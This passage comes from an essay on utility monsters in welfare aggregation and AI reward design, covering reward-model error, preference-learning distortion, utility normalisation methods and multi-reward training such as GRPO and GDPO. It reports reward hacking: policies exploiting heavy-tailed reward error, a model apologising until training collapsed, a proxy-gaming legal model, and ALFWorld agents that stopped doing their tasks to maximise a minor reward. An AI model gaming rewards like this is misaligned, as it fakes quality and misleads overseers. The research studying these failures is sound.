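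Extending the term from persons to objectives is reasonable, and jimrandomh had done the same in 2011, but the slope of the rewards doesn't fit the term here. In the trial with totals of 1,076 and 154, the neglected goal offered about seven times as much reward per unit as the favoured one. A planner who maximised the sum would have given the next units to the neglected goal, so the model was doing the opposite of feeding a utility monster. The model might have had some internal utility with a different slope, but the logs record only its actions and can't show that. "Runaway optimiser" is a better name, although even "optimiser" may overstate what the system was doing, since it was perhaps just counting up in fives.

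### When the score contains errors

One component can also take over when a system follows its objective faithfully and the objective is wrong. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices how to score any answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the score is only an estimate, we can write it as

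U = V + X,

where U is the learned reward, V is the answer's true value and X is the error.

Suppose the system picks the highest-scoring of a million answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same distribution, the winner scores about 6.9, and half of that is true value. If the errors instead follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often, the winner typically scores about 117. Only about 0.03 of that is true value, so the system has picked a roughly average answer with a very large error.

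A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the contrast in this example holds generally when error and true value are independent. They studied how the average true value of the answers a system keeps changes as it raises the minimum score for keeping them. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to its level before selection. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

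Developers usually guard against bad scores by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, because a model can then reach any average reward with almost no penalty.

A model can raise its average reward by making a few extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose training raises the combined probability of all answers that score above some high threshold to 10 divided by the threshold. Each of these answers scores at least the threshold, so together they add about 10 or more to the average reward. If rewards follow the t-distribution above and the threshold is 1,000, the model gives such answers 1 per cent of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. With a threshold of a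 million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases, yet the model behaves almost exactly as it did before training and is no more useful.

This proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep rising, in which case true value might rise too. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value of the best model's answers grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. A reward with an upper bound would also rule out the catastrophic case.

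The tail of the true value matters as much as the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which selection stays useful if true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. The same comparison helps determine whether an extreme utility reading is real or an error. A planner who reads a slope of 5,000 on some instrument has found a real monster only if slopes of that size are more common than faults of that size. If such slopes are much rarer than such faults, the reading provides almost no information about the being.

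### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They had the models score 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and had Starling also score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found nothing alarming either. A model that used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. These tests measured the whole reward rather than the error alone, but a heavy tail in the error would normally produce one in the reward too.

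The result was puzzling because Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had reported in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the answer's true value. In their example, true value is normally distributed, answers within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors, and all other answers have none. There is no heavy tail, and the errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores all go to mediocre answers, because only they can have large errors.

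More recent work tests this on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when N is 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores. A reward model can therefore do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still fail among the top-scoring answers, where selection takes place. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training, where errors among the best answers cause most of the harm.

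Gui and colleagues first ran simulations in which true value had an upper and a lower limit, with N up to 512. Under normal errors, the true value of the chosen answer kept rising with N. Under Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levelled off. In all 24 settings that used the four heaviest-tailed distributions, true value rose and then fell. Lighter versions of the t-distribution produced no clear fall by 512, though in theory they must eventually produce one. A curve that is still rising therefore doesn't show that the next increase in N is safe. When normal errors were largest for the worst answers, selection could do worse than picking an answer at random, even in a setting where the reward model's ranking accuracy was 0.83.

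Real reward models did better. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each question in two mathematics sets and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, increasing N never caused a statistically clear fall in correctness. When Tulu, one of the four, received only the answers, correctness on the harder set peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. In a larger public collection covering several subjects, failures in the top scores were rare and occurred only in code generation.

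Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, compared the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare answer much more common. They tested both penalties on rewards deliberately given heavy tails and against token-level attacks on the reward. In each setting, the Rényi penalty limited extreme scores better and kept the learned reward closer to a reference reward that stood in for true value. Heavy-tailed error is a proven danger, but the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured showed little sign of it. This is only limited reassurance, because the code-generation failures and the example of the mediocre answers show that selection can go wrong in other ways.

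Ordinary mistakes in a reward can let one term take over. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model being trained apologized more and more until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward made of surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. One feature, which depended mostly on answer length, ended close to 1.0 for nearly every answer.

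These cases resemble the broken terms that worried jimrandomh. They aren't monsters in Nozick's sense, because nobody benefits from the extra apologies or length, so a designer can remove the error without reducing anyone's welfare.

### How pairwise choices record strength of preference

Even a reward model without such faults can misjudge how much people care, because it learns from choices between two answers. Someone who slightly prefers an answer and someone who desperately needs it may both click the same button. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, infers strength of preference from how consistently people choose. It assumes that a person with utility function u chooses x over y with probability

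P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 4.6, a person who compares the best possible answer with the worst picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time. Between two answers of equal utility, the choice is a coin flip.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much utility can be lost when developers fit one reward model to the choices of people who want different things. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, that everyone has the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility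 they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 19 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 81 per cent get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With β at 4.6, the minority picks A 99 per cent of the time, and the majority picks against it only 61 per cent of the time. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, just like every other answer, and the data give no reason to prefer it. Yet its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for the others. In the worst case the ratio is

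(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on changes to the model | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most about 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

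The figures are for β = 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mixture. No method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning from one comparison per person. RLHF does worse, and its distortion has no upper limit if the pairs that people compare aren't drawn independently.

In the example with the 19 per cent minority, the people who care most get too little weight, which is the reverse of the utility monster problem. The ten-person example shows how this could protect the monster's neighbours. Suppose all ten choose between an equal split and the division that gives the monster 91 units and everyone else 1. To fit the assumptions, we divide all utilities by 455, so that the monster's utility from 91 units is 1. The monster then chooses its own division 98 per cent of the time. Each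 ordinary person prefers the equal split, but the difference is only 0.05 on this scale, so they choose it 55 per cent of the time. Overall, the equal split wins 50.06 per cent of the comparisons, which is practically a tie, even though its total utility before scaling is only 335, compared with 545 for the monster's division.

If the nine chose as consistently as the monster, the equal split would win 89 per cent of the comparisons. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same β. This assumption amounts to an interpersonal comparison, because it treats people who choose carelessly as if they cared little about the outcome. Normalising each person's utilities separately would compare people differently.

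The monster can't choose its own division more than 100 per cent of the time, however steep its slope, so the data can't reflect all of its extra utility. This is good if the slope is an error, but less so in a case like Chappell's, where the extreme utility belongs to a being in agony whose need would be lost from the data in the same way.

RLHF can also favour a small group, as Gölz and colleagues show in a case with three answers. Suppose β is again 4.6, and 5 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C. The other 95 per cent get 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B. C appears in the comparisons about a hundred times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often they beat C. B beats C about 5.9 per cent of the time, mostly because of the small group that prefers it, and A beats C about 5.0 per cent of the time. The reward model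 therefore scores B above A.

This does no harm if the language model can answer C. But suppose the original model almost never produces C, and the limit on divergence prevents training from making it common. The choice is then effectively between A and B, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B. Five per cent of users get everything they want and the rest get nothing. A planner who maximised the sum of utilities would have chosen A, because average utility is 0.21 with A and 0.05 with B. The result is therefore not a true case of a utility monster, though it looks like one. Nash learning would also select A, because A beats B in about 70 per cent of direct comparisons.

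## Rescaling every utility to a common unit

A person's preferences leave the unit of their utility open, so a designer can pick the unit that makes everyone's utility function equally large. This is normalisation. It multiplies each function by a constant, and sometimes shifts it, until all of them share some feature, such as the distance between the best and the worst outcome. The curves keep their shapes and only their heights change. (Utility in this section measures preference, except where the question is how much welfare a division produces.)

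A 2017 LessWrong proposal applied the idea to utility monsters by confining everyone's utility to the interval from −1 to 1. The planner adds up the utilities of all the good events that could happen to a person and divides each one by the total, then does the same for the bad events. If a monster's good events are worth a million each, they still total 1 after rescaling, the same as anyone else's. The proposal's premise was that nobody has a right to a greater capacity for utility than other people.

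Readers objected mainly to the details. Standard theory assigns utilities to whole outcomes, whereas the proposal assigned them to separate events and added them up. The author dropped the assumption that missing an event is exactly as bad as the event is good, after readers objected that a colleague's unexpected biscuits can please us without their absence hurting us on every other day. A fixed budget also leaves almost nothing for each event when someone could enjoy a very large number of them, because it has to be spread across them all. One reader rejected the whole project, arguing that morality requires feeding the monster.

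A designer can avoid the trouble with events by rescaling the utilities of whole outcomes, but must still choose which feature of the utility functions to make equal.

### Three ways to set the unit

Suppose u gives a person's utility for each available option, and σ(u) is the standard deviation of those utilities, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean.

| Method | Rescaled utility | What becomes equal |
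|---|---|---|
| Range | (u − min u) / (max u − min u) | Distance from the worst option to the best |
| Max-mean | (u − mean u) / (max u − mean u) | Distance from the average option to the best |
| Variance | (u − mean u) / σ(u) | Typical distance from the average |

If someone values three equally likely options at 0, 1 and 5, range normalisation divides by 5, max-mean by 3 and variance by about 2.2. The subtractions only move the zero point, so they don't affect the planner's choice.

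In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds max-mean the most appealing of these methods because an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one, and max-mean makes the utility gained by doing so equal for every utility function. His companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, interprets this gain as how much an agent that doesn't know its own goal would give up to learn it.

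All three methods require a list of options, and max-mean and variance also require a weight for each option. The monster's straight-line utility has no maximum until someone limits how much the monster could receive.

### The monster gets nothing

In the ten-person example, suppose each person could receive anything from 0 to 100 units. An ordinary person's utility then runs from 0 to 100, and the monster's from 0 to 100·s. Range normalisation turns 10√x into √x/10 and s·y into y/100, which removes the slope s. Multiplying both expressions by 100 gives 10√x and y, the original example with a slope of 1, so the monster gets nothing and each ordinary person gets 11.1 units.

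An ordinary person needs 11.1 units to move a third of the way from their worst outcome to their best, while the monster needs 33.3, so the method favours people who are easily satisfied.

If the true slope is 5, this division loses 245 points of total welfare, the same loss as when a designer wrongly changes the slope to 1. If the true slope is 100, the ten lose about 97 per cent of the welfare they could have had. Rescaling by range can reverse the injustice as easily as remove it. It stops the nine from suffering for the monster's benefit, but it could leave a being like Chappell's, whose agony each unit would relieve, to suffer so that the nine can have more.

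The other methods depend on how likely each amount is, so the next table compares two assumptions. In one, every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely for each person. In the other, every way of dividing the 100 units among the ten people is equally likely, so large individual shares are rare. The slopes are those the monster would need in the original example to get the same result.

| Method | Slope if all amounts are equally likely | Monster's units | Slope if all divisions are equally likely | Monster's units |
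|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Max-mean | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.82 | 0 | 1.54 | 5.5 |

The monster's true slope does not appear in the table. With variance normalization and equally likely divisions, each ordinary person gets 10.5 units and the monster gets 5.5, however much the monster gains from the units.

Changing the limits of the range can have an even larger effect. If the planner takes each person's range over 0 to R units, the sum is highest when every ordinary person gets R/4 units, as long as the stock is large enough. With R = 40, all ten people, including the monster, get 10 units each. With R = 10, the ordinary people get 2.5 units each and the monster gets 77.5. Choosing R therefore amounts to judging how much the monster's gains count, which normalisation was supposed to spare the designer.

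### A wish about the stars

Range normalisation can also shift weight between people with identical everyday lives. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 100 units of food, and each gets 10√x utility from x units. The only difference between them is that Ann badly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, which would give her another 300 utility.

Rescaling makes Bob the utility monster, even though Ann looks like one, because he has no extravagant wish. Ann's utility runs from 0 to 400 and Bob's from 0 to 100, so after rescaling, a gain from food counts a quarter as much for her as for him. The sum is highest when Bob has 16 times as much food as Ann, or 94.1 units to her 5.9. Under variance normalisation, Ann gets even less, only 2.4 units if odd and even are equally likely and all amounts of food from 0 to 100 are equally likely.

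Armstrong's version avoids this result by comparing the expected utilities of a machine's possible policies. If no policy affects the stars, Ann's wish adds the same amount to all of them and her range stays at 100. The problem returns if some policy could destroy a star, but with ruinous consequences. The planner would never choose that policy, but its availability would still widen Ann's range, and she would lose food as a result.

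A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making one dollar worth the same to everyone, so that far-fetched outcomes would not affect the scale. In the ten-person example, this preserves whatever division exists when the planner sets the scale. If everyone starts with ten units, rescaling makes one more unit worth the same to all ten, so no transfer can raise the sum. If the monster starts with 91 units, it keeps them for the same reason. The commenter conceded that anyone who hardly cares about dollars might receive an absurd weight.

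### Equal say

The most developed argument for variance comes from work on moral uncertainty. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and chooses the option with the highest expected value across theories. Each theory is treated like a person and weighted by its probability. Theories also lack a common unit, and an extreme one can act like a utility monster. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million probability to the view that only saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could justify a lie. If that view and its rivals put the same value on a life, this person can almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

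Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by the principle of equal say, that equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions. The rescaled numbers need not describe how strong anyone's preferences really are. A planner might need a common scale because no true comparison exists, or might know the true comparison and set it aside for fairness, which they suggest as one way to treat a utility monster. A designer who believes the monster's slope really is 5 can justify rescaling only by fairness, and has to accept the loss of welfare.

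Max-mean normalisation fails their test because it treats mirror-image theories differently. Suppose that under one theory, nine of ten options are good, with a value of 1, and the other is a disaster, with a value of 0. Under a second theory, nine are poor, with a value of 0, and the other is a triumph, with a value of 1. The distance from mean to maximum is 0.1 for the first theory and 0.9 for the second. After rescaling, the gap between the two kinds of option is therefore nine times as large for the first theory, though nothing about the case justifies giving it more weight.

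One case against range normalisation, which treats the distance between the best and worst options as equal for every theory, concerns Sophie. She is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism in which value cannot rise above ten billion happy lives or fall below ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. For absolutism, the difference between lying and telling the truth is the whole range. For utilitarianism, it is one five-billionth of the range, if saving a family of four is worth four happy lives. Under range normalisation, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if she gives absolutism a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

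Variance does better because rare extremes affect the standard deviation much less than they affect the range. Suppose absolutism forbids half of the options Sophie might face, so that a lie is two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. Suppose also that the utilitarian value of her options has a standard deviation of 100 lives, so that saving four people is worth 0.04 standard deviations. Weighted by probability, the rescue counts for about 0.04 and the lie for 0.02, so she should lie. But if the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the rescue counts for only 0.004 and she should tell the truth. The answer still depends on options that Sophie may never face.

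Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two proofs. One treats a theory as a point in space. A theory that values two options at −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1), and theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal where both numbers are equal. Indifferent theories have no influence, so a theory's distance from the diagonal can measure its say. With n options valued at p₁ to pₙ, and a mean value of m, the shortest distance is

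√((p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)²).

This distance equals the standard deviation times √n, so theories at equal distances have equal variances. The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same reasoning leads to range normalisation, so a designer who prefers range can accept the argument and dispute only how distance is measured. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider straight-line distance more natural but admit that it is not obviously correct.

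Their other proof borrows from the study of voting power. Suppose a theory becomes slightly more probable, and we don't know how the other theories will rank the options. The chance that this changes a choice between options A and B is proportional to the gap between the theory's values for them. If the choice changes, the result is better by that gap, according to the theory. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between pairs of options is twice the variance. A designer who cares only about the chance of changing the decision should equalise the average gap across theories instead of the variance.

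### Normalising each decision separately

A planner could recalculate the scale for every decision, using only the available options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this leads to cycles, whichever statistical method the planner uses.

| Option | Theory R (40 per cent) | Theory S (30 per cent) | Theory T (30 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

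When just two options are available, rescaling preserves only which one each theory prefers. R and T prefer B to A, so B wins with 70 per cent. R and S prefer C to B, so C wins with 70 per cent. S and T prefer A to C, so A wins with 60 per cent. The planner would therefore swap A for B, B for C and C for A without end. If the planner instead sets the scale once for all three options, the numbers in the table still apply, and the expected values of 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C give a consistent ranking.

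Using a separate scale for each decision also makes every decision equally important to every theory, although a choice about lying may matter enormously to one theory and hardly at all to another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scale by the average variance over all the sets of options that the person might face, weighted by their probability before any evidence comes in. They admit that this average is hard to calculate, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not how to make it. This reply is little help to someone building a machine, which needs a procedure. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a machine can estimate variance from a sample of policies, whereas range depends on extremes that a sample can miss.

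### Details that should not matter

Armstrong worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he is less convinced by variance normalization. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he checks which normalization methods have properties that seem desirable.

| Property | Range | Max-mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a utility function and its exact opposite the same scale | Yes | No | Yes |
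| Ignores duplicates of existing options | Yes | No | No |
| Ignores information that is irrelevant to everyone | Yes | Yes | No |

Range has all three properties, although Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the methods and sees no good reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale. None of the methods removes every incentive to misreport preferences.

He worries most that irrelevant information will affect the rescaling. Suppose Ann cares only about what a machine does on dry days and Bob only about what it does on wet days. Half of all days are wet, and the machine has two choices on each kind of day. Ann's and Bob's utilities start with the same variance across the machine's policies. Then an engineer lets the machine see, on wet days only, whether the paperwork is in blue or black ink. The machine can now follow policies that treat blue-ink and black-ink days differently. Many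 of these have middling results for Bob, so his variance halves and the rescaling makes his preferences count 1.4 times as much as Ann's. With a hundred shades of ink, they would count ten times as much. The range of Bob's utility doesn't change, because his best and worst policies are the same as before.

This is a serious fault in a machine that receives a lot of irrelevant data, but it comes from measuring variance across policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead average the variance over separate decisions. A wet day with blue ink offers the same two choices as any other wet day, so the ink doesn't change the average. Duplicate options can still change it, unless the weights treat the duplicates as a single option.

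Armstrong later looked for a method that would ignore duplicates without giving the worst outcome any role. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random policy in max-mean with a random dictator, a rule that picks one utility function by lot and then follows its best policy. If function i has probability pᵢ and best policy πᵢ, and D is the random dictator, the rescaled function is

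Uᵢ / (E[Uᵢ under πᵢ] − E[Uᵢ under D]).

The planner then adds up the rescaled functions, each weighted by its probability. How this method rescales a person's utility depends on everyone else's preferences, which is also true of bargaining solutions such as Nash's but not of the other methods in this section.

The planner uses the lottery only to set the scale and can still choose a compromise. Suppose each of ten people gets 1 from a different favourite option, 0.5 from a shared second choice and nothing from the rest. The random-dictator lottery would never pick the shared option. But all ten people get the same scale, so the planner chooses the shared option, which totals 5 while each favourite totals 1.

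Armstrong noticed that the method counts probability twice. Suppose one function has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each gets 1 from its own best policy and 0 from the other's. The random dictator gives the first function 0.9 on average, which is 0.1 short of its best, so the method multiplies that function by 10. It multiplies the second by about 1.1. After the planner applies the probabilities again, the first function has 81 times the weight of the second instead of 9 times. The same double counting happens if nine neighbours want a park and one monster wants a factory, because the random dictator already favours whatever the nine agree on. Armstrong considered using the square roots of the probabilities, but found that the obvious repairs make the result change abruptly when a probability approaches zero or two functions become alike.

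In the ten-person example, each person wants all 100 units, so no two people agree. The lottery gives everyone a tenth of their maximum utility. The method gives the same result as range normalisation, and the monster again gets nothing.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with fixing the scale before all the facts are known. Suppose a planner normalises two moral theories while unsure how large the universe is, and one of them values the total number of good lives. That theory gets nearly all of the planner's effort if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller. Armstrong suggested a separate scale for each possible size, but he was not satisfied with that either, because the theory would then have less weight in larger universes.

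### Normalised rewards in training

Engineers who train machines on several rewards have the same problem, since one reward may be much larger than another only because of how someone wrote the scoring code. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced an early remedy called PopArt. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns (the totals of reward over time) and uses them to rescale the returns on which the network trains. Whenever those statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units.

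Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one program to play 57 Atari video games, using separate statistics for each game to put their rewards on a common scale. Without PopArt, games with large or frequent rewards dominated the training. The program's median score was 0.3 per cent without PopArt and 107 per cent with it, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 per cent is human performance. Clipping large rewards, a common earlier fix, raised the median without PopArt to 60 per cent. But clipping changes the goal, because a program can then do better by collecting many small rewards than a few large ones.

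Developers now train many language models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean r) / σ(r),

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from that group of answers. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step. As *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out, the reward that varies most can then dominate the others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the rest, and weighted the rewards by their variances to prevent it.

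*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. The main aim was to preserve information. Suppose one answer earns neither of two possible points and another earns one or both. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 when the better answer earns one point, but −1.41 and 1.41 when it earns both.

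Separate rescaling also changes how much each reward counts. In one of their tasks, a model learns to call software tools. Correctness earns between −3 and 3 points, and proper format earns 0 or 1. Here is what would happen to a group of four answers, before the final rescaling across the batch:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
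| Right, proper format | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Right, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, proper format | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Under GRPO, correctness matters six times as much as format. Under GDPO they matter equally, so a right answer in a bad format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in a proper one. This is an improvement if the designer chose 3 and 1 without much thought, but if the designer meant them to set a priority, GDPO removes it and the designer has to restore it with weights.

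GDPO mostly produced better results than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool task five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the model used the correct format in 80.7 per cent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B trained with GDPO had 29.4 per cent accuracy, and 6.5 per cent of its answers were over the limit. With GRPO, its accuracy was 23.1 per cent and 10.8 per cent of its answers were over the limit. The original model had scored 29.8 per cent, but 91.5 per cent of its answers were too long, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. However, GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of the problem sets with the larger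 models.

Even with the rewards on equal scales, training favoured length because it was the easier goal. Both methods brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the AIME accuracy of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Normalisation equalises how much the rewards vary, but not how much effort an extra point takes, and in the ten-person example the gain per unit of resource determines who gets the next unit.

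Overlapping rewards can also gain weight. If two rewards measure nearly the same thing, GDPO counts it twice, much as the random dictator method gives more weight to functions that agree. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but adding it to GDPO's last step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards.

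Dividing by the spread is most dangerous when the spread is small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division makes training updates noisier for questions whose answers all earn similar rewards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how a minor reward can dominate training completely. Wang trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, and a much smaller reward encouraged the model to predict what it would observe next.

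Early in training, all of the attempts in a group often fail. The success reward is then the same for all of them, so nearly all the variation can come from the prediction reward. If that reward is λs, where λ is a small coefficient, its advantage is

(λs − mean λs) / σ(λs) = (s − mean s) / σ(s).

The coefficient cancels, so the minor reward influences the model as strongly as a major one would. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and each time the models ended with success rates of 1 per cent or less. They had learned to stay in situations where they could predict everything and to stop doing the tasks. The small reward had become the utility monster because the method set a new scale for each group of attempts. A planner who normalises every decision separately similarly treats trivial decisions as very important.

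When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the models did as well as models trained without the prediction reward. When Liu and colleagues made the same change to GRPO in the tool task, the model never learned the required format. The results probably differ because the small reward was a distraction in Wang's experiment but reflected a real requirement in Liu's.

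## Bounding or flattening the measure of value

Rescaling changes the height of a utility curve but not its shape, so the monster's ninetieth unit still counts for as much as its first. A designer can also change the shape. A concave transform, such as a square root, makes each further gain count for less. A hard bound sets a maximum that utility can't exceed. A target level makes additional units harmful once someone has enough. (Utility in this section measures experienced welfare, except in the part on training, where rewards stand for preferences.)

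### Square roots, logarithms and caps

Suppose the planner in the ten-person example takes the square root of everyone's utility before adding. With x units for each ordinary person and y for the monster, the total is

9√(10√x) + √(s·y),

which is highest when y = 0.4·s·x^1.5. At slope 5, each ordinary person gets 7 units and the monster 37, instead of 1 and 91. At slope 100, however, each ordinary person gets only 1.65 and the monster 85. The next table gives the monster's units under four treatments of utility.

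| Slope s | Plain sum | Square root | Logarithm | Cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.8 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 25 |
| 5 | 91 | 37 | 18.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 50.9 | 18.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 99.98 | 85.1 | 18.2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100 | 99.2 | 18.2 | 0.005 |

With the square root, an ordinary person's share shrinks more slowly as the monster's slope rises, but it still approaches zero. When the slope rises from 100 to 10,000, the share falls by a factor of about 19, compared with 10,000 under the plain sum.

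Taking the logarithm of each utility removes the effect of the slope s, because log(s·y) = log s + log y and the constant log s doesn't change the division. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms gives the same division as maximizing the product of the utilities, so this method amounts to a different combination rule. It can't handle a being with negative utility, like Chappell's sufferer, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

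Under a cap, a steeper monster gets fewer units because it reaches the maximum sooner. But the cap is hard to set, because it protects the others only if the designer already knows roughly how large ordinary utilities are. If the cap is 1,000 instead of 50, a monster with slope 10 keeps its 97.8 units, because they are worth only 978 points to it, while a monster with slope 100 gets 10 units.

The two methods also fail in different cases. If the monster's slope is 100, the square root preserves about 86 per cent of the welfare the ten could have had, and the cap of 50 preserves about 3 per cent. If the true slope is 1 and the reading of 100 is an error, the cap preserves nearly all of that welfare and the square root preserves only two thirds.

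Unlike a plain sum, both methods need a meaningful zero. When the monster's slope is 5, adding 100 points to its utility reduces its share under the square root from 37 units to 27. Under the cap, the monster gets nothing, because it starts above the maximum. If the planner subtracts 100 points instead, the monster needs 30 units to reach the cap and gets all 30. So a designer who uses either method has to decide how well off each person is to begin with, as well as how much each gains.

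Taking the square root of total utility, instead of each person's utility, would not change how the planner divides the units, because the division with the highest total also has the highest square root. Flattening the total matters only when the planner is choosing between gambles.

### Correcting a reading for likely errors

A designer who flattens the utility curve because measurements can be wrong could calculate how much flattening the errors justify, as Will_Sawin suggested in the comments on jimrandomh's post. If some value terms occasionally break, the planner should replace each calculated utility with the average true utility of the cases that produce it. This average is close to the calculated utility when that utility is small, and much closer to zero when it is large. Sawin called the resulting function an S-curve.

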